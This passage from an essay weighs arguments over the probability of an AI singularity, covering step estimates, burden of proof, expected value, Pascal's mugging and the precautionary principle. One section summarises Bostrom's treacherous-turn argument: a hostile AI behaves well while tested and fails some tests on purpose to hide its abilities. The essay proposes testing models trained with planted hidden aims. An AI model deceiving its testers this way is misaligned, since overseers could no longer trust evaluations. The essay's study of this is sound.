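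A reader who cannot choose within the wide ranges might take the middle of each, which gives just under 14 percent. If each step is instead equally likely to be at the bottom or the top of its range, the average of the eight possible combinations is also just under 14 percent. But six of the eight give 8.1 percent or less, and about two thirds of the average comes from the one combination in which every step is at the top, meaning that every assumption in favour of a singularity is right. Bates makes a similar point about the risk of an AI catastrophe in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, arguing that averages mislead when the uncertainty in a chain of steps spans several orders of magnitude. The average is still the right number for someone who has to place a single bet.

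### Dividing the story differently

The lower limit of 0.2 percent also depends on Nielsen dividing the story into three steps. Someone could split B into three claims: that the machines can improve their own design, that the gains keep coming instead of shrinking, and that shortages of chips and slow experiments do not hold them back. By Nielsen's rule, a person without deep insight into these questions should give each claim a probability of at least 0.1. The minimum for B then drops from 0.1 to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001, and the lower limit for the whole story falls a hundredfold without any new evidence.

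| How someone tells the story | Lowest result | Highest result |
|---|---|---|
| One step, between 0.1 and 0.9 | 1 in 10 | 90% |
| Nielsen's three steps | 1 in 500 | 73% |
| Five steps, with B divided into three | 1 in 50,000 | 59% |
| Ten steps, each between 0.1 and 0.9 | 1 in 10 billion | 35% |

A consistent person's credence would not change in this way. Someone who gives B a probability of 0.1 and then divides it into three steps has to choose probabilities that multiply to 0.1, such as about 0.46 each. The rule that no step may go below 0.1 is at fault. It contradicts itself if people apply it to everything they don't understand, because there could be eleven mutually exclusive outcomes, and giving each at least 0.1 would make the total exceed 1.

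A 2011 LessWrong post, *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, gives an example of how wrong such estimates can be. If nobody had studied the safety of particle accelerators, its author might have put the chance that a powerful one would destroy the universe at 20 percent, after reading some convincing blog posts by someone who had never studied the physics. That estimate would have been wrong by many orders of magnitude. A reader replied that 20 percent could still be a sensible credence for someone who knew nothing else, just as 50 percent is sensible for a coin toss nobody has looked at yet. The reader has a point, but such a credence mostly reflects how little the person holding it knows.

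Advocates can also answer that many routes may lead to the same outcome. Luke Muehlhauser, in a draft that the post quotes, compared an intelligence explosion to the evolution of eyes or the emergence of markets, which can happen in many ways. He added that people tend to underestimate the probability of such events. The arithmetic partly supports him. If there were ten independent ways to build human-level AI, each with a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 89 percent.

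How much the extra routes raise the probability of a singularity depends on what they have in common. In the post's example, Mary will go to the supermarket if she is hungry, thirsty or needs a coffee machine, but only if she has money and the shop is open. Similarly, all ten routes to human-level AI lead to a singularity only if machines at that level can keep improving themselves quickly. If the chance of that is 10 percent, the ten routes together give about a 9 percent chance of a singularity, and even a thousand routes could not give more than 10 percent.

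Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell remarked in 2011 that any prediction can be rephrased to sound as if it depends on indefinitely many conditions. The number of steps or routes to an outcome is therefore very weak evidence of how likely it is. The useful evidence concerns the step that all the routes share, which for a singularity is mainly the return on research effort.

### The burden of proof

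Thorstad puts the burden of proof on advocates of the singularity hypothesis. He holds that their claim is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, because it would be very unusual for any quantity to keep growing at an accelerating rate through so many multiplications. Nielsen instead thinks that anyone who won't treat the singularity as a serious possibility owes a deep and carefully argued account of why it won't happen.

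Probability theory defines an "extraordinary" claim fairly exactly, as one that had a very low probability before the evidence came in. Suppose some evidence is 20 times as likely to appear if a singularity is coming as it is otherwise. Someone who initially gave a singularity a probability of 1 in 1,000 should raise it to about 2 percent, while someone who started at 1 in 10 should raise it to about 69 percent. They agree about the strength of the evidence but reach very different conclusions because they started with different probabilities.

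How plausible a singularity seems at the outset depends on what people compare it with. Kurzweil compares it with the whole history of technology. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe his view that each technology grows quickly and then levels off, but is followed by one that grows faster, so progress as a whole stays exponential. He traces this pattern back to the Big Bang. If he is right, a singularity would continue the trend, and the sceptics are the ones making an extraordinary prediction.

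In 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal production doubled, and he later extended it to thought. He expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His forecast and von Foerster's failed population forecast are good reasons to start with a low probability of a singularity when the main evidence is an extrapolated curve.

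Fisher and Severini also distinguish people who think that an AI-driven transformation is inevitable from those, like Bostrom, who think it is only likely. They conclude that the claim of inevitability carries a formidable burden of proof. The argument that a singularity cannot be ruled out makes a weaker claim than either, so Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence has much less force against it. Giving something one chance in 500 doesn't require such evidence. But this weaker claim, though easier to defend, also gives less reason to act.

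Confident denials have also proved wrong. In a later essay, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a senior American military chief, said the atomic bomb would "never go off". Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well. Without an understanding of chain reactions, it seems absurd that bringing together two lumps of metal, each small enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city.

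People remember Leahy because he was wrong, but they rarely record the cases in which an expert rightly dismissed a bad idea. The same episode shows how advocates can meet the burden of proof. As Nielsen points out, Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein brought President Roosevelt more than an intuition. They said which materials would split and why, and explained how a runaway process would follow.

### Cowen and the safe uncertainty fallacy

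The economist Tyler Cowen starts from the same ignorance but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) argued that nobody at the beginning of printing or fossil fuels had any real idea what they would lead to, and that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI either. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including human extinction, as pretty unlikely. He also thought that people argue themselves into pessimism because it is much easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than how a changed world would work.

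The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy, as he defines it, is to say that a situation is completely uncertain and conclude that it will be fine. Suppose astronomers spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. Nobody could say what would happen, and hardly anyone would find that reassuring. Alexander considered three ways of making Cowen's argument stronger and rejected all of them:

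- Perhaps the probability should start low because hardly anything threatens to kill all of humanity. Alexander answers that this depends on the comparison. None of the hundred or so major inventions since farming has killed everyone. But he also counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species arose, and in his telling it wiped out its predecessor every time.
- Perhaps extinction is only one possible future among a hundred. Anyone could make that list longer by inventing more futures, and there is no reason to think that the items on it are equally likely.
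- Perhaps people should assume that a danger is zero until someone proves it. Alexander recalls that doctors used this reasoning about the new coronavirus, saying there was no evidence that it spread between people when nobody had yet studied the question.

The second reply is the reverse of the objection to Nielsen's minimums. Dividing up the alternatives can make a singularity look unlikely, just as setting a minimum probability for each step can make it look likely. Alexander's own rule of assigning 50 percent under total uncertainty has the same problem. Applying it to each of Nielsen's three steps gives C a probability of 12.5 percent, while applying it to C directly gives 50 percent. Alexander did not use the rule for AI, however. He put the risk of extinction at 33 percent after thinking about the question at length.

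Cowen called Alexander's version a gross misrepresentation, in a reply that the newsletter *AI 6 Agents of Change* (2023) quotes. He had a good case, because he never said that everything would be fine and he expected a great deal of disruption. He argued for going ahead mostly because he thought nobody could choose to keep things as they were. In his view, the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending anyway, a pause would help China, and there was no prospect of international cooperation. He also supported AI safety research and had funded some of it.

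Alexander replied that what can be done about a danger is a separate question from how harmful it is. If China will not stop burning coal, that affects what other countries can do about climate change, but it does not make the warming less harmful. This distinction seems right, but Cowen's practical case does not commit the fallacy, and Alexander's starship example does not answer that case. Cowen also wrote, however, that the risk from AI should not impress people very much because it was only one distant possibility among many. That is a judgement about probability, and radical uncertainty cannot support it. Radical uncertainty also fits poorly with his own long-term forecast that the good from AI would considerably outweigh the bad.

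### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) object to any use of such numbers in government. They discuss the probability that AI will cause human extinction, but most of their reasoning applies equally to a singularity. A forecaster can base a probability on similar past events, as a car insurer does with accidents, but there are no past superintelligences to count. A forecaster can also use a well-tested theory. Scientists can work out how often very large asteroids hit the Earth from the thousands of small impacts they have observed, but no comparable theory exists for the progress of technology or for losing control of a machine. That leaves personal judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good record.

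Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record would not help. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, so she reports a one-in-a-million chance as one in a hundred. She is wrong only about rare events, and each mistake barely worsens her score. Someone would have to score about a hundred million forecasts with one common method, or about a trillion with another, to be 95 percent sure of detecting that she is the worse forecaster. Nielsen's reasonable person also never goes below a minimum probability, but that minimum is much higher than 1 percent.

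Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions have to justify their estimates. Thorstad's burden of proof applies to what people should believe, whereas this one applies to what a government may impose. Someone who thinks a singularity is quite likely could therefore still accept Narayanan and Kapoor's standard.

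Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She points out that anyone who calls a risk "negligible" is also making a forecast, only a vaguer one. She thinks people can forecast events without close precedents. In December 2021, Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 at 34 percent. They raised it to 45 percent in late January and 70 percent by 11 February, while some newspapers were still predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasts were a success, but the forecasters could follow events from week to week and learned the answer within three months. Nobody forecasting a singularity has had that kind of feedback.

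Hickman also argues that stating probabilities as numbers lets others see how people would change their minds. In her example, a sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, an event the sceptic considers 1 percent likely. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of reaching one in a thousand already implies a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's estimate. Hickman's mistake supports Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that very small probabilities mean little even to the people who state them. It also supports her case for using numbers, because readers could not have detected the inconsistency if she had written "very unlikely".

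Another reply applies the argument from uncertainty to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. In a comment on AI Snake Oil, the blog where their essay appeared, Aryeh Englander asked how they could know this if forecasts about AI are so unreliable. He agreed that governments should prefer policies that help even when the risk is negligible, but thought the policies should also help when the risk is high. The unreliability of the numbers favours neither side, but it does mean that an official who cites Nielsen's 1 percent should be able to say where each factor came from.

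### Faith and hidden aims

Other sceptics think that belief in a singularity rests on faith. In 2012 the logician Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues compared the singularity with the miracles of Christianity, describing both as weighty, unseen and distant in time. They argued that neither strict deduction nor observation supports the belief, but they did not conclude that a singularity will never happen.

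Vinge replied that pure deduction is not much use outside mathematics, and that people who plan for the future have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. His reply is convincing about deduction, since almost no forecast can be proved that way. The charge that belief in a singularity rests on faith is strongest against people who say that one is certain. Someone who gives it a probability of a few percent isn't relying on faith, but still needs a reason for that estimate.

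The philosopher and lawyer John Danaher made a narrower comparison in 2015. His paper *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* begins with an old argument against the existence of God. A deer dies slowly in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. The suffering appears to serve no purpose, so it probably serves none, and a good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. Sceptical theists reject the step from "appears" to "probably" because, they argue, God knows far more than people do and may have reasons that people could never grasp.

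Danaher finds the same reasoning in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argues that the obvious safety check, testing an AI many times in a closed environment, could not show that it was safe. A hostile superintelligence would know why it was being tested and behave well until it was too strong for anyone to stop, which he calls a treacherous turn, so no amount of good behaviour would be evidence of good aims. It might also fail some tests on purpose to hide its abilities, so poor results would not show that an AI was weak. Danaher remarks that IBM's Watson, the computer that had won a television quiz show, might already have been biding its time.

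Danaher sees two ways to respond. One is to treat this as absurd, like refusing to believe that the sun will rise tomorrow because past sunrises prove nothing, and to go back to careful testing. The other is to accept it, in which case people should be far more worried than Bostrom is and should shut down all AI research immediately. Danaher does not choose between them.

A middle position is possible because the value of a test depends on how often a hostile AI would fail it. Suppose people think there is a 10 percent chance that an AI has hostile aims, and that a harmless AI would always pass. If a hostile AI would always pass too, the probability stays at 10 percent however many tests they run. If a hostile AI would fail half the time, one pass lowers the probability to about 5 percent, and ten independent passes lower it to about 0.01 percent. Researchers could estimate the failure rate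 by deliberately giving an AI a hidden aim and seeing how often the tests expose it. The estimates would be less reliable for AIs much cleverer than the ones used in these trials, so Bostrom's worry would remain for those AIs, but it would no longer apply equally to all of them.

### What a testable version would look like

Bostrom's point about hidden aims concerns whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. The claim that machines will improve themselves at an accelerating rate is easier to test, if someone specifies what to measure, by what date, and which result would count against it. Nielsen specifies none of these for B. A better version might be that, with a company's staff and computers held fixed, each doubling in the efficiency of its algorithms will take less time than the one before, for five doublings in a row, by 2032. Advocates and sceptics could each say in advance how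 much a result against their view would change their estimate of B.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer forecasts of milestones to forecasts of extinction, but they give an example of how a poor choice of measure can make a milestone forecast uninformative. In 2024, Metaculus users gave a 96 percent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The question defined this as performance in university examinations in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96 percent but thought governments could learn almost nothing from it.

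In Marginal Revolution (2023), Cowen complained that he could not find a single refereed paper with a formal model showing that the risk from AI was high. He thought people who believed the whole world was at stake should be obsessed with producing one. Richard Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI, admitted that researchers had not tried hard enough to write formal papers, but he doubted that a model would help much. He wanted to establish that the danger was a credible scientific hypothesis, which would make it worth investigating regardless of whether people put its probability at 10 percent or 90.

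Several formal models of an intelligence explosion now exist, and they partly support both men. As Ngo expected, they have not settled the question, since small changes in the assumptions turn an explosion into a slowdown. But they have shown which quantities would decide it, such as the return on research effort, and nobody could have learned that from the bare claim that an explosion is possible.

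*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for checking whether the people who make decisions about AI understand them well enough. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried the method on the argument of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a case of great uncertainty and very high stakes. They found that an argument needs some tie to evidence or theory at every level of uncertainty. The tie may be a direct measurement when little is uncertain, but it may have to be a theoretical argument that others can examine when a great deal is.

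Nielsen, who by 2024 took the danger much more seriously, doubts that advocates can ever provide the detail that Szilard and Einstein did. If a person can already describe a route to catastrophe, it did not take a superintelligence to find it. A convincing warning would probably lead people to prevent the disaster, so nobody would see the warning confirmed. Anyone who worked out a detailed route would also have good reason to keep it secret. These reasons fairly explain why the case for catastrophe stays vague, but they would also keep a false alarm from being exposed. None of them applies to the acceleration that is supposed to come first, which AI companies could already measure and report.

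## Low probability and very large stakes

Nielsen's most sceptical reasonable person puts the chance of a singularity at 0.2 percent. Many advocates of caution think that even a chance this small justifies action, because so much is at stake. They reason with expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. (The precautionary principle offers a different route to caution, one that can do without probabilities.)

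Suppose there is a 0.2 percent chance of a singularity that kills all eight billion people alive. This is harsher than Nielsen's story, in which the transformation might also be good. The expected loss is 16 million lives. If some measure cuts the chance by a hundredth, from 0.2 to 0.198 percent, it saves 160,000 lives in expectation. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) cites GiveWell's estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that price, the measure would save more lives per dollar in expectation than bed nets if it cost less than $800 million.

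This argument doesn't require astronomical numbers or an interest in the far future. People who make it tend to discuss only the probability and the stakes, but the result depends just as much on how much a measure would reduce the risk. The reduction of one part in a hundred used here is invented, and nobody knows the figure for any real measure.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) applies the same reasoning to public debate. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. For example, emergency doctors examine many patients who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse. Price suggests commercial flying, with roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that threatens the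 species. A 0.2 percent chance is 20,000 times that limit. He concludes that anyone who wants to set the worry aside, including an expert, carries a heavy burden of proof.

Price's rule is a convincing guide to which dangers deserve attention, since investigating a danger costs little. It gives much less support to expensive measures, because their costs must also be counted.

### Counting people who might live later

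"Astronomical Waste" (Bostrom, 2003) argued that the largest loss in a catastrophe would be all the people who would never exist. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would prevent more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses a tiny fraction of the possible future lives, while extinction loses all of them. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so for a utilitarian who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

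In a 2013 paper he also considered a more modest future, in which a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. If the measure in the example protects all of them, it is worth 200 billion lives instead of 160,000, although neither the danger nor the measure has changed.

The same paper repeats the argument with 10^52 future lives, a figure Bostrom gives a 1 percent chance of being right. He writes that cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is then worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives". In *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, a forum user tried to repeat the sum and could not make sense of it. Bostrom's inputs give 10^30 lives, but his answer is 10^20, so he understated the result by a factor of ten billion. The error makes no difference to his conclusion.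 That is a reason to be suspicious of the method, because if an error that large doesn't matter, hardly any evidence about the size of the future could matter either.

Thorstad grants that creating happy lives is good but objects to the arithmetic. The 10^16 people would exist only if humanity survived for ten million centuries. Humanity would have to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million in every century to have even one chance in a hundred million of surviving that long. Yet many people who make this argument put the risk in the present century at 15 to 20 percent.

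Suppose the risk stays at 20 percent a century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last five centuries on average, counting this one, or about 40 billion lives at today's population. The measure is now worth 800,000 lives, which is five times the original figure but far below 200 billion. A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics points out an odd consequence of models like this: someone who thinks the risk is a hundred times higher than others do should be a hundred times less enthusiastic about reducing it, because the future they are protecting is much shorter.

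Advocates can reply that the risk is high now but will fall permanently once humanity is through a dangerous period. That would restore most of the 200 billion, and it might be true, since a safe superintelligence could protect people from other dangers. But it is another prediction about superintelligence, and without it the figure is only 800,000.

Other people doubt that failing to create someone is a loss at all. Bostrom considered this view in 2003. If extinction costs each living person about 40 years and nothing else counts, he wrote, preventing it is very important but does not outweigh everything else. He took the view much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), which counts only existing people and includes what they might gain. If superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live for another 1,400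 years on average, against about 40 now. Launching it at once, with a chance x of killing everyone, raises average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If people gained only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33 percent. When he allows for safety research making a later launch less dangerous, waiting is often best, but usually for less than ten years.

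Bostrom once valued a percentage point of safety at ten million years of delay, but he now gets single-digit years because he counts only people alive today. He says he has left future generations for later work. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, still finds the paper reckless. He argues that the calculation misdescribes even the people it counts, because many of them care about the generations after them. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

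The worked example should also count the benefits Bostrom describes. About 170,000 people die every day. If a singularity that ended all death were as likely as a fatal one, at 0.2 percent, each day of delay would lead to 340 more deaths in expectation. The measure would then save more lives than it lost only if the delay were shorter than about 470 days.

### Pascal's mugging

In a thought experiment philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands $10 and threatens to use magic powers to harm people if you refuse. Suppose you think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth, and he names a quadrillion victims. The expected harm from refusing is then a thousand victims, so anyone who simply maximizes expected value has to pay. Assigning a lower probability doesn't avoid the problem, because he can always name a larger number. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's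 argument that a chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. Bostrom himself published a version of the mugging in 2009, which *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that’s a good thing* lists among the objections to letting tiny chances of enormous outcomes determine decisions.

Advocates of caution mostly answer that their probabilities are not tiny. Price makes this reply about AI, and one in 500 is far larger than one in a trillion. Staff at the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, gave the same answer when Karnofsky interviewed them for GiveWell in February 2011. Some of the institute's supporters had told him that its project was worth funding even if the chance of success was infinitesimal. He rejected this argument as Pascal's Mugging, and the staff agreed: "Others may invoke Pascal's Mugging on our behalf but we don't."

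The reply works for the danger itself but less well for one person's contribution to preventing it, which may have a very small chance of making any difference. In a discussion with Karnofsky in the comments on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), the philosopher Nick Beckstead compared such a contribution to voting. A voter in some American swing states has about one chance in ten million of deciding a presidential election, yet people don't call voting a case of Pascal's mugging. An effort with the same chance of cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would lower that risk by one in a billion on average, and Beckstead thought a lifetime of well-chosen donations could plausibly do as much. He admitted that the comparison was imperfect, because millions of people vote while few work on preventing extinction.

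Karnofsky answered that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure, so small numbers alone did not bother him. He used "mugging" to mean a case where he knew only that the probability seemed very low, and where his mind wasn't precise enough to pick a number low enough to justify refusing. Beckstead replied that people can often be confident of a minimum probability even when they can't name an exact one. This is Nielsen's approach, and it has the same weakness, because the minimum also needs some basis.

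Karnofsky's definition seems better. The odds of winning a lottery are tiny, but they can be used in a calculation because they come from counting tickets. A guess of one in a billion that could as easily have been one in a trillion is weak support for any conclusion, however large the stakes it is multiplied by.

### What it costs to ignore small chances

A simpler defence against the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The naturalist Buffon proposed this in 1777, with a threshold of one in 10,000, and the philosopher Bradley Monton defended a similar rule in 2019.

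One difficulty with applying Buffon's threshold to a measure's effect is that the result depends on whether measures are judged separately or together. In the worked example, the danger has a probability of one in 500, well above the threshold, but the measure changes that probability by only one in 50,000, so someone applying the threshold to the change would reject the measure. Ten such measures would together change the probability by one in 5,000, which is above the threshold, so the same person would accept all ten as a package.

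Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that the trouble goes deeper than the choice of threshold. Imagine that you are certain to save one life. Someone offers to multiply the number of lives by ten if you accept a 1 percent smaller chance of saving them. This seems a good trade, and so does the next one on the same terms. After a thousand trades you have about one chance in 23,000 of saving 10^1,000 lives, and otherwise you save nobody. There are only three ways to respond:

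- Accept the final gamble, and others with chances as small as you like. Beckstead and Thomas call this reckless.
- Refuse at some point, and so pass up an enormous gain to avoid a slightly greater risk. They call this timid.
- Hold that every trade was an improvement but that the last position is not better than the first. This gives up transitivity, the principle that a chain of improvements must end somewhere better than it began.

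Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, prefers the reckless answer because he thinks the alternatives are worse. For example, a theory might avoid huge gambles by making each extra happy life count for less the more good there already is in the world. He objects that the value of saving a life today would then depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt, so someone deciding where to donate might first need archaeological evidence. Christian Tarsney looks for a middle position in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018). He argues that it is rational either to take a long shot at an astronomical gain or to prefer a likely, ordinary good.

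Philosophers have not resolved this paradox, but the case for caution about a singularity may not depend on a solution. If the chance of disaster is near 0.2 percent and a measure has a noticeable effect on it, an ordinary calculation is enough to make the case. The paradox matters for Bostrom's largest numbers, which he uses to argue that effort is justified even when its chance of success is a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point.

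### How far to trust a rough estimate

Karnofsky located the mistake at an earlier step in the argument, where rough estimates are taken at face value. His example in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) is a choice between two restaurants, one with three reviews averaging 5 stars and the other with 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would sensibly pick the second. The website BeerAdvocate adds ten average reviews of 3.66 stars to each beer's own, so beers with few reviews score closer to the average. With that formula, the restaurants would score about 4.0 and 4.7.

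For charities he used a formula that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, worked out for him. It starts from a prior, a view of how much good such actions usually do, and combines this with the new estimate, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. With a prior of mean 0 and spread 1, an estimate of X with an error of s shrinks to

X / (1 + s²)

| Estimate | Adjusted value if the error is 1 | Adjusted value if the error is as large as the estimate |
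|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.001 |

In the last column, larger claims are worth less. This answers the mugger, because he weakens his threat each time he adds victims. It also explains why Karnofsky was unimpressed by people who assume a 99.99 percent chance that their estimate is worthless and multiply it by the remaining 0.01 percent. The result still grows without limit as the claim grows, even though the discount sounds very conservative.

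Toby Ord agreed in the comments that people should adjust their estimates, but he thought a bell-shaped prior was wrong for cases like the mugging. The shape matters a great deal. Under Karnofsky's prior, the chance that any action is really worth 100 is less than one in 10^2,000, so the prior rules out large values before anyone looks at the evidence. If instead one action in a thousand were worth 100 and the rest nothing, the same rough estimate of 100 would leave a value of about 0.16, sixteen times the 0.01 that Karnofsky's prior gives. Most of that 0.16 would come from the new prior, though, since the average action would already be worth 0.1. Karnofsky seems right that a very rough estimate should hardly move anyone, but his figure of 0.01 comes largely from the prior he chose.

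Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, declined to recommend the Institute to donors. The Institute hoped to develop a theory of "Friendliness" that would give a superintelligence safe goals. Karnofsky thought that switching on such a system would end badly more than 90 percent of the time, even if a hundred experts had checked the design, because nobody could have tested it first. He wanted people to build tools that only recommend actions, as Google Maps suggests a route, rather than agents that act. He also thought it more than 90 percent likely that the theory would turn out to be irrelevant, and compared some of the work to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use. He concluded that if the Institute had any effect on the risk of extinction, it would increase that risk. His other concerns included the theft of $118,803 from the Institute in a year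 when its budget was $541,080.

Karnofsky expected advanced AI to be mostly a tool, which looks wrong now that Claude leads so much of Anthropic's research. But he accepted the probability and the stakes all along, and doubted that this particular group would help. In the same post, he called reducing existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy. According to the Alignment Forum's page *Holden Karnofsky*, he left his job as chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2024 to work on security risks from advances in AI.

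### The chance that the argument is wrong

Estimates of a very low risk deserve suspicion too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is flawed, the total risk is just over one in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility of a flaw. A flaw rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic, since one study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny given to those in top journals.

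Their main example is particle colliders. Before a collider at Brookhaven in New York began work, physicists used an argument of about 30 steps to calculate that the chance of its turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter was below two in a billion a year. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, although nobody would have been alive to observe the opposite. Their correction lowered the estimated risk further, to under one in a trillion. The physicists had been right that the danger was small, but they had based their confidence on a faulty argument.

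A confident sceptic about the singularity is in a similar position. Suppose he finds the growth argument so weak that he puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million. If there is a 10 percent chance that his reasoning has a flaw, and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe if it does, his overall estimate should be about one in a thousand. Even a reasonable argument can have a 10 percent chance of being flawed. Thorstad's suggestion that researchers might already be near the best possible algorithms was reasonable when he made it, but in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI's models found a faster way to multiply very large matrices.

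Much depends on the 1 percent, however, and Ord and colleagues admit that this term is the hardest to estimate. When an argument against something fails, a person returns to what she would have believed without it, and Nielsen and Thorstad disagree about that initial belief. The correction also lowers estimates close to 100 percent, so it counts against near certainty that superintelligence will kill everyone. It barely changes a moderate estimate such as 10 percent.

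The claim that a measure would help can be flawed in the same way, but allowing for error doesn't always raise the estimate of its effect. A probability near zero has almost no room to fall, so allowing for error pushes it up, whereas a measure's effect can be negative. If a flawed argument meant only that the measure did nothing, an even chance of a flaw would reduce the expected number of lives saved from 160,000 to 80,000. But the measure might also do harm, as Karnofsky feared the Institute would. Suppose it raises the risk by one part in a hundred when the argument for it is wrong. With a 60 percent chance that the argument is right, the measure saves 32,000 lives in expectation. At 50 percent it saves none, and at 40 percent it causes 32,000 additional deaths.

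Adding Bostrom's 10^16 future people multiplies each of these results by 1.25 million. The gain of 32,000 lives becomes 40 billion, the loss also becomes 40 billion, and the zero stays at zero. Ord and colleagues use this fact to answer the objection that their reasoning would forbid people to drop a pencil in case it destroyed the world. Nobody knows of any way it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel. The same reasoning applies to a measure against a singularity unless its supporters can explain why it is more likely to help than to harm.

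## The precautionary principle applied to a singularity

An expected value calculation needs a probability, and nobody can defend one very well for a singularity. The precautionary principle is meant for such cases. It is a family of rules that permit or require protective action before anyone has shown that a serious harm is likely, and governments have applied it mostly to the environment and public health. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one motive for the principle was regret over cases such as asbestos. Regulators waited for proof that asbestos caused lung disease, which often came too late to prevent severe damage.

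### Harm, evidence and remedy

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson argued that every version of the precautionary principle specifies how bad a harm has to be, how strong the evidence has to be that an activity might cause it, and what people should then do. Two people can both appeal to the principle and recommend opposite policies because they have filled in these three parts differently.

A well-known weak version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992. It bars states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out one reason for delay but does not require action. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) quotes a strong version from the UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature, under which, when "potential adverse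 effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". A government that followed this literally would have to stop most AI research, because nobody fully understands the effects of even current systems.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden favour making developers prove their products safe before selling them, but admit that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks enough international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to read such a reversal into a treaty on the River Uruguay. Their more modest claim, that the precautionary principle entitles states to act, has better support. In a dispute about asbestos, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body accepted that a government may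 rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists.

Extinction is severe enough to meet the harm threshold of any version of the precautionary principle, and the remedy is a matter of choice. Whether a version applies to a singularity therefore depends mainly on how much evidence it requires.

| Evidence demanded | Does a hostile singularity qualify? |
|---|---|
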